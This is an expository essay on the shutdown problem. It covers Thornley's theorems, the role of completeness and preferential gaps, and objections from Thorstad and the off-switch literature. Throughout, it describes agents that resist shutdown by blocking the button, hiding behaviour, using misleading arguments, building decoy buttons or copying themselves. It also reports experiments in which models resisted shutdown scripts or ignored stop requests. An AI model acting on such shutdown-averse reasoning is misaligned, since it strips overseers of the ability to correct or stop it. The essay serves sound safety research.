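# The Completeness Axiom in Shutdown Impossibility Theorems

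## The shutdown problem and what it means for preferences to be complete

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable artificial agent that people can still turn off. It belongs to AI safety, but much of the work on it uses decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to. Since 2015, researchers have proved several theorems suggesting that the problem is hard. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent competent enough to be useful will often try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. One of those conditions is completeness, roughly the assumption that the agent either prefers one of any two options or treats them as exactly equal. We need some definitions before asking how much of the difficulty comes from completeness and whether an agent with incomplete preferences would leave the button alone.

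### Where the problem comes from

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They studied a shutdown button as a simplified model of correction, because switching a system off is the crudest way to correct it. Their agent maximizes expected utility, which means it gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and takes the action with the highest total. They wanted a utility function that met five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

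The ban on causing the button to be pressed guards against agents that want to be switched off. If such an agent cannot reach the button itself, it may deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, cut the list to three parts. The agent should

1. shut down when the shutdown button is pressed,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
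3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Some existing systems pose no shutdown problem. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does not represent the possibility of being turned off and has no way to prevent it. The problem arises when an agent knows about the shutdown button, has a goal that shutdown would interrupt, and can disable the button, copy itself to another server or persuade people not to press it.

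Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defines the problem slightly differently. He replaces the button with any request to shut down, and he drops the ban on causing such requests because an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The theorems discussed here concern Thornley's three-part version.

Thornley also starts from preferences and states each condition on them separately, whereas Soares and colleagues started from an expected utility maximizer. Such an agent's preferences are automatically complete, because expected utilities are real numbers and, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Soares and colleagues therefore did not need to list completeness as an assumption. If Thornley's conditions together imply that an agent will manipulate its button, then an agent that reliably leaves the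 button alone must violate at least one of them, and a designer can go through the list asking which.

### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

In Thornley's framework, the environment is in some state at each timestep and the agent takes an action. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, or informally, one possible life of the agent. Its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. If an agent makes five paperclips at the first timestep and four at the second, and is shut down at the third, its trajectory has length two.

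An agent rarely knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs. If the agent is wrong about how likely someone is to press the button, the lottery contains the wrong probability. A single trajectory counts as a lottery that gives that trajectory probability 1, so any condition on all lotteries also applies to trajectories.

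The agent has preferences over these lotteries. Thornley takes weak preference as basic and leaves it undefined, but "weakly prefers X to Y" means roughly that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Thornley then defines the other preference relations by whether the agent weakly prefers X to Y and whether it weakly prefers Y to X.

| Weakly prefers X to Y? | Weakly prefers Y to X? | Name of the relation |
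|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preferential gap |

"Prefers" on its own means "strictly prefers." An agent that "lacks a preference" between X and Y could be in either of the last two rows.

**Completeness** is the condition that for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It rules out gaps (the bottom row of the table), where the agent has no preference between two lotteries but isn't indifferent between them either. So if an agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between X and Y, it is indifferent between them. Preferences with at least one gap are incomplete.

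**Transitivity** is the condition that if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, then it weakly prefers X to Z.

**Option Set Independence** is the condition that the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available. For example, an agent violates it if it weakly prefers X to Y when those are the only two options, but not when Z is also available. (Thorstad calls it Menu-Independence.) Every proof relies on this condition, because without it a claim such as "the agent prefers X to Y" would have to specify the other available options, and a preference found in one choice could not be combined with a preference found in another.

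### Telling a gap from indifference

Indifference between two options looks the same as a preferential gap, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Slightly improving one option can distinguish them, since an indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a gap may still prefer neither.

Thornley's 2024 post *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* illustrates indifference with two identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. Any change to the amount in one envelope ends the indifference. If you add a dollar, you prefer that envelope, and if you remove a dollar, you prefer the other.

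Preferences over ice cream can work differently. In an example from Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, a customer chooses among pistachio, mint, and mint with chocolate chips. On Monday the chips have not arrived, and the customer might take either pistachio or mint. On Tuesday the chips are available, and the customer might still take either pistachio or mint chocolate chip. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and the customer is certain to take mint chocolate chip over plain mint. The customer therefore prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but adding the chips does not make them prefer mint to pistachio.

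Thornley calls an option preferred to X a sweetening of X, and an option dispreferred to X a souring of it. An agent is indifferent between two options if it lacks a preference between them and every sweetening or souring of either would create one. It has a preferential gap if it lacks a preference and at least one such change would not create one. Other changes still may. For example, Thornley's customer would prefer the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint.

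No single utility function can describe this customer. Suppose a function did assign each flavor a real number *u*, so that the customer preferred one flavor to another exactly when the first had the higher number.

- The customer lacks a preference between pistachio and mint, so neither number is higher: *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint).
- The customer lacks a preference between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, so *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint chocolate chip).
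- It follows that *u*(mint) = *u*(mint chocolate chip).
- But the customer prefers mint chocolate chip to mint, so *u*(mint chocolate chip) > *u*(mint), which contradicts the line before.

Choosing different numbers does not remove the contradiction, because it does not depend on their size. Thornley concludes that a single number per option is too little to describe the customer's preferences, though one could instead conclude that the customer is confused. The mathematics gives some support to Thornley's conclusion, because a set of utility functions can represent preferences that a single function cannot. Suppose one function scores pistachio 3, mint chocolate chip 2 and mint 1, and a second scores mint chocolate chip 3, mint 2 and pistachio 1. Say that the customer weakly prefers one flavor to another exactly when both functions score it at least as high. Both functions score mint chocolate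 chip above mint, so the customer strictly prefers it. They disagree about pistachio against either kind of mint, so both of those comparisons are gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a general result of this kind for lotteries in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They showed that some set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences under the standard axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness, and a technical condition on the set of prizes.

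### Incompleteness before AI

Work on incomplete preferences predates the shutdown problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the argument from small improvements in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa. Aumann built a theory parallel to the standard one of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), without assuming that an agent can compare every pair of options.

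Philosophers found the same pattern through questions about value. Joseph Raz described a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. Ruth Chang, who in 2002 called this the Small Improvement Argument, accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they can still be compared. On Chang's view they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. John Broome and others suspect that "better than" is vague, so there may be no definite answer to whether one career is better, just as there is none to whether some people are bald.

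In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) deny that incomparability exists, while granting that most of the philosophical literature is against them. They defend the principle that if two things can both be assessed for some quality, then one of them has at least as much of it as the other. They treat this as part of the logic of words like "more" and "as", just like the rule that if the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, then the soup is better than the dessert. They also extend the principle to verb phrases such as "like at least as much", so the dispute concerns attitudes as well as goodness.

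Even if they are right, an agent with gaps probably remains a workable idea for design purposes. Their argument concerns what comparative sentences mean. If it succeeds, it might be a mistake to describe the ice cream customer as liking neither flavor at least as much as the other. The customer could still make exactly those choices on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Whether the choices are enough for a gap depends on what "preference" means, and Thornley has used the word in two ways.

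### Two readings of "preference"

Weak preference is basic in the 2024 paper, and a single assumption connects it to behavior. If the agent disprefers one available action to another, it reliably does not choose the first. This assumption runs only from preference to choice, so it leaves open what an agent does when it lacks a preference.

The 2025 paper defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y. It lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose stochastically, with some chance of picking each. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term for something an engineer can observe and train, and doesn't claim that it captures the word's ordinary meaning.

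Suppose a customer has no view on pistachio against mint but says "pistachio" every time out of habit. On the first reading, this customer may have a gap in their preferences, while on the second they prefer pistachio. Thornley applies this to machines, arguing that standard training methods can produce agents that settle on one fixed action in each state, and that such agents have complete preferences in the behavioral sense, whatever may be going on inside them.

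On the behavioral reading, the improvement test also has to define indifference and gaps. An indifferent agent and an agent with a gap both choose at random between X and Y, so repeating that choice cannot distinguish them, and the 2025 paper therefore uses sweetenings and sourings to define the two relations. On the earlier reading, half of the test follows from Transitivity: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y. The other half is not guaranteed, because an agent could in principle have a gap so narrow that the slightest change to either option closes it. The later definition would count that gap as indifference. This case is contrived, and gaps wide enough to matter for shutdown are gaps on both definitions.

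Another possibility is that an agent without a preference keeps whatever it already has. Several economists and AI researchers read incomplete preferences this way. Thornley objects that some choices may have no obvious status quo to keep.

### "Useless or manipulative"

Thornley writes that the theorems "suggest" that agents meeting the conditions will "often" try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. This is weaker than a natural summary of the theorems, that every artificial agent must be either useless or manipulative. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon come close to this stronger claim in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), where they credit Thornley with proving that no agent can be both shutdownable and useful in a standard decision-theoretic framework.

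The weaker wording is the accurate one, because the three theorems are stated in terms of preferences, patience and what follows from them, not usefulness. Consider an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. Its preferences are complete and transitive, they do not vary with the options available, and it has no preference about its button. The theorems allow for this agent, so ruling it out requires a separate premise that such an agent would be useless, which is hard to dispute in this extreme case.

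For more realistic agents the premise needs an argument, which Thornley gives by example. An agent built to discover facts must generally prefer discovering more facts to discovering fewer, at least when comparing lives that end at the same timestep. Otherwise nobody could rely on it to choose the life with more discoveries. Thornley introduces this claim about what competence requires with "plausibly", and it is plausible but unproven. Thorstad questions a different step, from button manipulation to disaster. Even an agent that would ordinarily resist shutdown might comply if people urgently asked it to stop and it took the request as evidence of danger or cared at all about human preferences.

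## The First Theorem: agents act on their preferences about the button

Thornley's First Theorem is roughly that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to cause the press. Completeness is not among the premises, so the theorem also applies to agents with preferential gaps. An agent with a gap between the two outcomes has no preference about what to do to the button, but this does not mean it will leave the button alone.

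### The shutdown-influencing state

The theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three available actions.

| Action | What the agent does | Probability of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Tries to stop people pressing the button | *f* |
| Leave | Leaves the button alone, under full human control | *g* |
| Cause | Tries to bring about a press | *h* |

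The probabilities are the agent's own, with *f* lower than *g* and *g* lower than *h*. Pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately; otherwise it keeps running. The agent's choice of action affects only how likely each outcome is. If nobody presses the button, for example, the agent expects the same future whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. An agent that would reliably choose Prevent in such a state is "shutdown-averse", and one that would reliably choose Cause is "shutdown-seeking".

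Real attempts at manipulation take time and resources, so the state is artificial. Thornley's Third Theorem accounts for this. The artificiality serves to avoid an objection that a reader raised on the forum LessWrong, where Thornley posted a version of the paper, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*. The reader argued that a good agent constantly lowers the chance of a press by behaving so well that nobody wants to press. An agent that had to keep the probability constant might stir up fears about AI to offset its own good conduct. Thornley agreed that agents should not keep the probability constant in general. In a shutdown-influencing state, however, the agent can influence only the chance of a press, so it can't lower that chance as a side effect of good conduct.

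### The six conditions

The theorem assumes Option Set Independence and Transitivity, together with four further conditions.

**Backward Induction.** The agent predicts which lottery it would choose or receive at the next timestep, for each action it could take now and each state that could follow. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each current action gives. The agent needs to think only one step ahead. It can still care about the past, because the lotteries are over whole trajectories, including the actions it has already taken.

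**Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation** means that the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it chose in shutdown-influencing states. The agent may care a great deal whether somebody presses the button, but it has no intrinsic preference about whether it tried to influence the press.

**Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If an agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it is also indifferent between that lottery and any lottery made by moving probability from one part to the other. For example, the lottery 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z yields X with probability 0.1, Y with probability 0.4 and Z with probability 0.5. An agent that is indifferent between X and Y must also be indifferent between this lottery and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.

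**Better Chances.** For any lotteries X and Y and probabilities *p* > *q*, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers the mixture *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y to the mixture *q*X + (1 − *q*)Y. The first mixture gives a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y than the second.

None of the six requires the agent to be able to compare every pair of lotteries.

### The proof

Write Pressed(Leave) for the lottery the agent expects if it chooses Leave and somebody presses the button, and Unpressed(Leave) for the lottery it expects if it chooses Leave and nobody does. Use the same notation for Prevent and Cause. By Backward Induction, the agent treats its three actions as these lotteries:

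- Prevent gives *f* Pressed(Prevent) + (1 − *f*) Unpressed(Prevent).
- Leave gives *g* Pressed(Leave) + (1 − *g*) Unpressed(Leave).
- Cause gives *h* Pressed(Cause) + (1 − *h*) Unpressed(Cause).

**Lemma 1. The agent is indifferent between all three pressed lotteries, and between all three unpressed lotteries.** Each trajectory that could result from Pressed(Prevent) has an equally probable match in Pressed(Leave), and vice versa. Matching trajectories differ only in the agent's attempt to manipulate the button, so the agent is indifferent between them by Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Swapping every trajectory for its match therefore only moves probability between trajectories the agent is indifferent between. By Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, the agent is indifferent between Pressed(Prevent) and Pressed(Leave). The same argument works for the other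 pairs of pressed lotteries and for every pair of unpressed lotteries.

It also works for a mixture that no available action gives, *f* Pressed(Leave) + (1 − *f*) Unpressed(Leave). This mixture combines the outcomes of Leave with the probabilities of Prevent. The agent is indifferent between it and the lottery that Prevent gives.

**Lemma 2. The same relation holds between the unpressed lottery and its pressed counterpart in all three pairs.** Suppose the agent prefers Unpressed(Prevent) to Pressed(Prevent). By Lemma 1 it is indifferent between Pressed(Prevent) and Pressed(Leave), so it prefers Unpressed(Prevent) to Pressed(Leave). It is also indifferent between Unpressed(Leave) and Unpressed(Prevent), so it prefers Unpressed(Leave) to Pressed(Leave). The same argument works for a preference in the other direction and for indifference.

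Thornley's lemma also explicitly covers gaps. Suppose the agent has a gap between Unpressed(Prevent) and Pressed(Prevent). If it had a preference between Unpressed(Leave) and Pressed(Leave), or were indifferent between them, the same relation would hold for the Prevent pair, which contradicts the supposition. So it must also have a gap between Unpressed(Leave) and Pressed(Leave).

Lemma 2 relies on a rule that Thornley takes from the economist Amartya Sen: if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it prefers X to Z. This rule follows from Transitivity without Completeness. The agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so it weakly prefers X to Z. Suppose it also weakly preferred Z to X. Since it weakly prefers Y to Z, it would then weakly prefer Y to X, which contradicts its strict preference for X over Y. So its preference for X over Z is strict. A similar argument shows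 that an agent that is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z must prefer X to Z.

Suppose the agent prefers some unpressed lottery to its pressed counterpart. By Lemma 2, it prefers Unpressed(Leave) to Pressed(Leave). The hybrid gives Unpressed(Leave) a probability of 1 − *f*, which is higher than the 1 − *g* that Leave gives it. By Better Chances, the agent therefore prefers the hybrid to the lottery that Leave gives. It is indifferent between the hybrid and the lottery that Prevent gives, so it prefers Prevent to Leave. Parallel reasoning shows that it prefers Prevent to Cause. Thornley assumes that an agent reliably avoids an action if it prefers another available one, so this agent reliably chooses Prevent. If the agent instead prefers some pressed lottery to its unpressed counterpart, the same argument with the preference reversed shows that it reliably chooses Cause.

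For example, let *f* be 0.1, *g* be 0.5 and *h* be 0.9. Suppose an agent values discovering facts, and expects to discover two in total if somebody presses the button and five if nobody does. If it maximizes the expected number of facts, Prevent is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 facts, Leave is worth 3.5 and Cause is worth 2.3, so it chooses Prevent. The theorem requires only that the agent prefers the unpressed outcome and that Prevent makes this outcome most likely, so the facts don't need numerical values.

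Another reader of Thornley's post found the result insubstantial and the proof longer than necessary. The reader argued that if we treat lotteries the agent is indifferent between as interchangeable from the start, the three pressed lotteries reduce to one lottery, P, and the three unpressed ones to another, U, and the result then follows from Better Chances. That is a fair description of the argument, and the shortcut also works for incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that the detail helps in finding solutions, because it shows which conditions a designer could try to break.

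### An agent with a gap between the outcomes

Thornley states the theorem for agents that prefer the unpressed outcome and agents that prefer the pressed one. The same premises also imply that an agent with a gap between the two outcomes has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause. By Lemma 2, such an agent has a gap between Unpressed(Leave) and Pressed(Leave). If it preferred Prevent to Leave, it would also prefer the hybrid to the lottery that Leave gives. These two differ only in the chances they give to Unpressed(Leave) and Pressed(Leave). Better Chances is an "if and only if", so the agent would have to prefer Unpressed(Leave) to Pressed(Leave), which contradicts the gap. Every other preference among the three actions leads to a contradiction in the same way.

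We can show that such an agent can satisfy all six conditions by representing its preferences with two utility functions, as we did for the ice cream customer, but comparing expected values. We use the probabilities from the numerical example, and a button press is good according to one function but not the other.

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value if pressed = 2, unpressed = 5 | Expected value if pressed = 5, unpressed = 2 |
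|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

The functions rank the actions in opposite orders, so the agent has a gap between every pair. Leave is in the middle of both rankings, but none of the six conditions requires an agent to pick the middle option.

Thorstad omits the "only if" half of Better Chances and restates the rest for weak preference: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, it weakly prefers a higher chance of X. Without the "only if" half, the condition does not settle what an agent with a gap prefers. Thorstad's version is also too weak to prove the original theorem. An agent could prefer U to P, rank every uncertain mixture of them between the two, and be indifferent between all these mixtures. It would satisfy his version, but if *f*, *g* and *h* all lie strictly between 0 and 1, it would have no preference for Prevent.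 The slip does not affect his objection to the theorem.

In the LessWrong comments, Thornley described a lack of preference among the three actions as the goal, and wrote that agents with no such preference wouldn't resist shutdown. The premises don't support that conclusion, because the assumption connecting preference to choice only rules out dispreferred actions, and the agent disprefers none of the three. The later, behavioral definition makes the problem worse, since under it the agent would sometimes choose Prevent. In a 2025 paper, Thornley accepts that an agent that resisted shutdown at random would be a bad result. The remedy proposed there depends on manipulation having some downside for the agent, and on further conditions that keep manipulation from benefiting it.

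If the agent were indifferent between U and P, it would also have no preference among the three actions, so a gap has no advantage over indifference in the setting of the First Theorem.

### Breaking a different condition

A designer might hope to keep completeness and give up another condition. For each condition, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help to keep the agent from manipulating its button.

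Backward Induction and Better Chances are poor conditions to give up, judging by the first question. An agent that violates Backward Induction doesn't think even one timestep ahead, so it is hard to see how it would be useful. Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for sensible action under uncertainty, at least in the direction the theorem uses. We would not want a medical system that preferred a patient's recovery to their death but did not prefer to make recovery more likely.

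Useful agents could perhaps violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but Thornley sees no way for the violations to help. The second condition is a little weaker than Independence, the standard axiom of expected utility theory that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes the preference between them. Thornley chose the weaker condition to make the theorem more general, but later concluded, in the comments on *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, that the gain was small, because essentially every decision theory people endorse that violates Independence also violates the weaker condition. Agents that follow those theories therefore fall outside the theorem, but that alone does not make them safe. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may still act to raise the probability of an outcome it prefers.

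Option Set Independence looks more promising. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function that adjusts to keep the agent indifferent to the button being pressed. Thornley gives an example of how this could make preferences depend on the available options. Let option A be avoiding shutdown with utility 1, B shutting down now, and C avoiding shutdown with utility 2. With only A and B available, the correction makes the agent indifferent between them. With C also available, the correction makes it indifferent between B and C instead, so it prefers B to A. A commenter disputed the example, arguing that Armstrong's agent behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximizer that believes nobody will press the button, and that such an agent's preferences don't vary with its options. The exchange ended without agreement. Either way, Soares and colleagues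 had already found several ways in which these agents fail to be shutdownable. Even where the correction works as intended, the agent is only indifferent, so it has no reason to choose Leave.

### Training an aversion to manipulation

The natural condition for the agent to violate is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. An agent trained to dislike manipulating its button would have a reason to choose Leave even if it preferred to keep running. Thornley doubts that this training would give us much assurance, because the aversion might be too narrow or too weak.

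Training an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button might teach it too narrow a lesson. Suppose we put the agent in an environment where it can block a person's way to the button, and we give it lower reward when it blocks than when it doesn't. After enough episodes, it reliably lets the person through. But a capable agent could keep people from pressing the button in many other ways. It could hide behavior they would object to, talk them out of pressing with misleading arguments, get other agents to do the blocking, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the button. We could train against each of these. The agent might then have learned a general aversion to manipulation or just a list of specific things to avoid, and nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which.

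Thornley thinks the list is a real possibility because the general concept is complicated. Thornley (2025) illustrates this with two ways of avoiding an early shutdown: manipulating the user, which counts as resistance, and satisfying the user, which does not. Telling them apart requires knowing a good deal about what people want. The paper also gives four reasons why training for the aversion might fail: the rewards might be wrong, the agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, we can't check what it has learned, and it might begin working against its trainers partway through.

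*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), which Thornley co-authored, offers some evidence about how far good behavior carries over from one setting to another. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, then measured how seven models responded across 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Most models complied nearly always. But the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one coding benchmark and 11.7% on another. Kimi K3 failed in 0.3% of tests on the first and 3.9% on the second. Someone who had tested only on the first benchmark would have been too optimistic about both models.

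Without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 0% non-compliance to 23% on the second benchmark, perhaps partly because it could not tell who was asking. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 out of 32, while Qwen stopped for none. So an agent has to learn whose requests count, as well as to obey them. These tests do not measure button manipulation, because a model that just carried on with its task counted as non-compliant. They also do not show what a model would do after training aimed specifically at an aversion. They do suggest that good results in a single setting are not enough to infer a general disposition.

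The aversion might also be general enough but too weak. It could outweigh everything the agent might gain in training, but in deployment the agent might find a far larger opportunity. Thornley's Third Theorem suggests that patient agents will sometimes give up a lot to influence the button, and they may treat acting against an aversion as another sacrifice.

One answer is to rank the aversion above the task, so that no gain in the task could outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues propose such a ranking, called a lexicographic utility. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, much as alphabetical order depends on the second letter of two words only when the first letters match. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar ranking and proves that, over a single step, the resulting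 policy leaves the predicted probability of a successful shutdown unchanged.

In theory, giving compliance absolute priority solves the problem of weakness but not that of narrowness. If the agent's idea of compliance doesn't cover decoy buttons, prioritizing compliance doesn't protect against them. Benavoli and colleagues point out that complying with a shutdown instruction is a fairly unambiguous requirement compared with most moral ones, which is true once somebody has given the instruction. But Thornley's examples are mostly of agents that keep people from giving it, and "do nothing that improperly affects whether people ask" is much harder to specify. A strict ranking may also make the agent less useful. If the agent ranks options first by the probability of a successful shutdown, a one-in-a-billion difference in that probability overrides any amount of useful work.

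Thornley still sees a role for trained aversion, which the 2025 paper calls "Reliable Aversion." The paper describes it as likely to be one of the first lines of defense, with incomplete preferences as a backup.

### What changes when somebody asks the agent to stop

Thorstad thinks the First Theorem misses how a request can change an agent's preferences, because in a shutdown-influencing state nobody has asked the agent for anything. He gives the example of his dog, which picks something up on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once he has asked, it would rather let go. He therefore adds an earlier step, at which a human may request shutdown and the agent takes the request into account before choosing what to do about the button.

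An urgent request to stop gives the agent evidence that continuing will end in disaster. The fact-discovering agent expected to discover five facts if it kept running and two if somebody pressed the button. If, after an urgent request, it assigns a 10% chance to a catastrophe that it scores at −100, continuing is now worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so it prefers that somebody press the button.

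The theorem still holds. Its lotteries are based on the agent's beliefs when it chooses, and an agent that has updated in this way satisfies all six conditions and reliably chooses Cause. This is still a failure by Thornley's standard, but not by Thorstad's, which doesn't prohibit causing shutdown.

For support he cites *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 8 on average.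 The robot therefore has an incentive to keep its off switch working, because the human's decision gives it useful information.

The result depends on the robot's goal, its uncertainty and the human's competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of what the human wants will find waiting optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise warns that deference degrades when the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), getting an agent to aim at a human's utility is itself a difficult open problem.

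Even with a shared goal and a rational human, private information can remove the incentive. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is written for an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, their average payoff is at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. So the best policy for both of them sometimes takes the decision away from the human.

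Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will not be indifferent between a trajectory in which it complies with a request to stop and one in which it resists that request. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Thornley's doubts about trained aversion answer this part of the objection fairly well. A dislike of disobeying shutdown requests is an aversion to manipulation, even if it comes from a general concern for people rather than from training on buttons, and it too might be narrow or weak. Thorstad replies that nobody would need to train the specific aversion unless agents were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop, and that the claim that they would be needs a separate argument. He is right that Thornley doesn't give one. Thornley argues that it is hard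 to build agents that always do what we want, but an agent could fall well short of that and still care enough to stop when people warn it of disaster.

Thornley's argument is less effective against the point about evidence, but that point has limits. A request to stop is bad news only for an agent that cares about what worries the humans. An agent that cares only about paperclips would learn from it mainly that somebody is about to press the button. An agent that hides its behavior so that nobody thinks to ask never receives the evidence at all, and Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem still requires agents not to prevent requests. A real concern for human preferences might also rule out hiding, but then the agent would be refraining because of that concern rather than because of evidence from a request.

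Thornley's argument gives designers good reason not to rely on an agent's goodwill, but it does not show that an agent would probably continue to catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Experiments with current models are consistent with both views. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which fits Thorstad's view that clear requests matter. But Biyani and colleagues found that in recorded sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the request and confirmed that it was genuine. Those failures were rare,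 at 1.4% of all responses in that setting, and only unfinished code was at stake.

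## The Second Theorem: completeness gives capable agents preferences about shutdown

Under the conditions of the First Theorem, an agent that prefers its button pressed, or prefers it unpressed, will act on that preference. So a designer might look for an agent with no preference either way. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that such an agent will be hard to find if its preferences are complete and it cares enough about its task to be useful.

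### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose an agent satisfies all three and lacks a preference between two lotteries, X and Y. Then:

1. Any lottery the agent prefers to X, it also prefers to Y.
2. Any lottery the agent disprefers to X, it also disprefers to Y.
3. Any lottery the agent prefers to Y, it also prefers to X.
4. Any lottery the agent disprefers to Y, it also disprefers to X.

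None of this mentions shutdown. The theorem becomes relevant when X is a short life and Y is a long one.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent's lack of a preference between X and Y must be indifference. This is the only step in the proof that uses Completeness.

**From indifference to the four conclusions.** The rest of the proof uses two consequences of Transitivity from the proof of the First Theorem. If the agent prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, it prefers A to C. It also prefers A to C if it is indifferent between A and B and prefers B to C.

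Now take a lottery that the agent prefers to X. Because the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it also prefers that lottery to Y. For the same reason, if it prefers X to a lottery, it also prefers Y to that lottery. Swapping X and Y gives the other two conclusions.

This proof takes weak preference as basic. Thornley instead defines indifference by the improvement test in *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem*. The theorem then follows from Completeness alone, without Transitivity, because the four conclusions only state what indifference means.

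### Six short lives and six long ones

The talk also gives the smallest example of how the theorem applies to shutdown. An agent can have one short life or either of two long lives, and it prefers one long life to the other. Under the theorem, it must have a preference between the short life and at least one of the long lives. If it lacks a preference between the short life and the worse long life, it must prefer the better long life to the short one, which gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If it lacks a preference between the short life and the better long life, it must prefer the short life to the worse long one, which gives it a reason to cause the button to be pressed.

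Thornley gives a larger example with an agent built to discover facts. The agent can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, so it has six possible lives of each length. Among lives of the same length, it always prefers more facts to fewer.

Pairing each of the six short lives with each of the six long ones gives 36 pairs. If the agent lacks a preference between the short life with three facts and the long life with two, it prefers every long life with three or more facts to that short life, and prefers that short life to every long life with one fact or none. So for each short life, there is at most one long life where the agent lacks a preference between the two, and vice versa. The agent therefore lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in at least 30.

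The agent reaches the maximum of six indifferent pairs only if it cares about the number of facts and not about the length of its life. If it is indifferent within two different pairs, the pair with the better short life must also have the better long life, because otherwise its preferences would form a cycle. There are six short lives and six long ones, so the only way to match them all in order is zero facts with zero, one with one, and so on. The table shows which life this agent prefers in each pair.

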